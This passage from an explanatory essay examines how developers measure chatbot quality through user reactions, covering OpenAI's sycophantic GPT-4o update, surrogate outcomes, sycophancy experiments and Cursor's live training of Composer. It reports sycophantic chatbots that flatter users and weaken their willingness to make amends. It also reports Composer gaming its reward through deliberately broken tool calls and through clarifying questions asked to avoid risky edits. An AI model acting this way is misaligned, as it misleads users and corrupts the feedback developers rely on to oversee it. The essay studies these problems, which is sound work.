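An A/B test also measures only the difference between two versions, so it will not show any flattery they share. OpenAI went back to its March version, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them.

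OpenAI said it would block future launches over problems such as hallucination, deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and, for some releases, run an early phase with volunteers. Volunteers are not a random sample, so their average rating is not a reliable estimate for users in general, but they can describe a problem, which users cannot do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

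### Surrogate outcomes

Clicks, hearts and thumbs are surrogate outcomes, quick measurements that stand in for a slower outcome of real interest. Medicine has many of them. A drug trial may measure blood pressure because it would take years to count strokes. The risk is that the treatment affects the slow outcome in ways that the quick one misses. If S is the short-term reaction and W is the long-term outcome, a simple linear version of the problem is

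ΔW = γΔS + δ

ΔS and ΔW are the new model's effects on the user reaction S and the outcome W. γ is the change in W that comes with a one-unit improvement in S, and δ is the new model's effect on W by all other routes. A randomized trial measures ΔS. A log that follows users over time can provide an estimate of γ, though confounding may distort it. Estimating δ requires recording W in the trial. S is a safe surrogate for W only if δ is zero or small.

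OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Han and colleagues give a reason to trust their own short-term signal, hearts. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. But this compares different users, and happier users may both leave hearts and stay. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the effect here would be tiny. The 28% gain moved the heart rate from 0.1% to 0.128% of responses, which would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02% if the first-day share is also counted per response. Halving the number of follow-up questions could easily have a larger effect, in either direction, and that effect is part of δ.

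If a trial and the log both record S, the trial cannot expose this problem by contradicting the log. Suppose that in both, users give a thumbs-up to 70% of candid answers about their business plans and 80% of flattering ones. A month later, 60% of those who got a candid answer are glad of what they did, compared with 50% of those who got a flattering one. Experimental grounding would find no error in the log, because it compares only the thumbs-up ratings from the two sources. The developer would see a 10-point advantage for flattery in both sources and train the model toward it, even though the share of users who are glad a month later is 10 points lower with flattering answers.

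In one of the randomized experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot randomly assigned to be sycophantic or not. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that recorded only ratings and return visits would pick it. But they also judged themselves more in the right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

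Whether less willingness to apologize is a harm depends on who was at fault, and nobody judged that for the participants' own conflicts. A second experiment avoided this problem by having 804 participants read dilemmas in which Reddit users had already judged the narrator to be wrong, and respond as if they were the narrator. Sycophantic answers lowered their willingness to make amends by about 1.5 points. Both experiments measured intentions right after the conversation, so they show a change in judgment but not what people later did. A later version in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, in which a single interaction again reduced people's willingness to take responsibility.

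A longer trial helps only if it measures something new. The users in OpenAI's A/B test were already coming back more often, so a longer test that counted visits might have made the update look even better. Usage is also a doubtful measure of benefit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a reason not to count every extra visit as a success, though it does not prove that heavy use harmed them, since unhappy people may use a chatbot more. A company could instead keep a small random group on the old model after a release and ask both groups, months later, how the advice they followed turned out.

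Rare harms need a separate measure because they barely change an average. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential for distorting users' beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand Claude conversations. If an update raised such a rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, a developer would need to check about 23,500 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. An AI classifier can check that many, whereas thumbs ratings would cover only a small and unusual share. But the classifier must not favor flattery as users' ratings do. Sharma and colleagues also found that, on synthetic prompts, even a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the answer with more potential to mislead or disempower the user.

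### Fresh reactions during training

In 2026, some companies still followed the older order of training a model first and then testing it on users. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes an AI search feature on the Chinese platform RedNote, whose developers trained a new model and then compared it with the existing one by giving each a random 10% of live traffic. Other companies have started using live reactions closer to the point where they generate outputs or train the model.

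At Meta, Lee, Samson and colleagues (*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, 2026) trained a reward model on an advertiser's past randomized experiments and used it to guide a language model that rewrites human texts. They then used a new randomized test to choose among the texts. In the main test, 40 of the rewritten texts competed with 10 human ones as promotional emails to 5.1 million recipients. The first batch of emails was split equally among the texts, and later batches favored texts that were likely to be the best.

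The text that the reward model ranked first finished 43rd of 50 in the trial, so releasing it without a test would have been a mistake. The model had ranked the eventual winner 19th. The best AI text drew 45.1% more opens than the best human one, and the top six were all written by AI. However, there were four times as many AI texts as human ones, and if the two kinds were equally good, AI texts would still take the top six places about 24% of the time. Two further campaigns showed similar gains, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they also had far more AI texts than human ones. The reward model's ranking of the 50 added little. Its top 30 included five of the six texts that beat the best human one, but 30 texts picked at random would include at least five of them 22% of the time. This comparison may understate the model's usefulness, since it had already helped select the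 AI texts from a larger pool. As with AdLlama, Lee and colleagues measured engagement, not purchases.

The coding company Cursor trains its Composer model continuously on live user reactions. Its March 2026 post *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor serves the current version to users, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model and checks it on benchmarks. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. Composer samples its responses at random, so chance decides which response a user sees for a given request. Because nearly all the data come from the current version, Cursor mostly avoids the problem of old logs that overlap poorly with what the current model would produce. Users still choose the requests, and the company still has to decide which reactions count as a reward.

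Cursor ran a separate A/B test, but its post omits the test's size and length. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Keeping an edit is a better sign of quality than a click, because the programmer has to work with the code afterward. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which may have made users less impatient.

Training on fresh data did not stop Composer from gaming its reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because these calls never received a negative reward. By discarding the examples, Cursor had in effect introduced selection into feedback, and it fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions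 instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is less likely to succeed in live training because users trying to get something done will object. This is plausible for code, where users can easily notice a missing edit. In the experiments on sycophancy, however, the people whose judgment had shifted gave the chatbot higher ratings.
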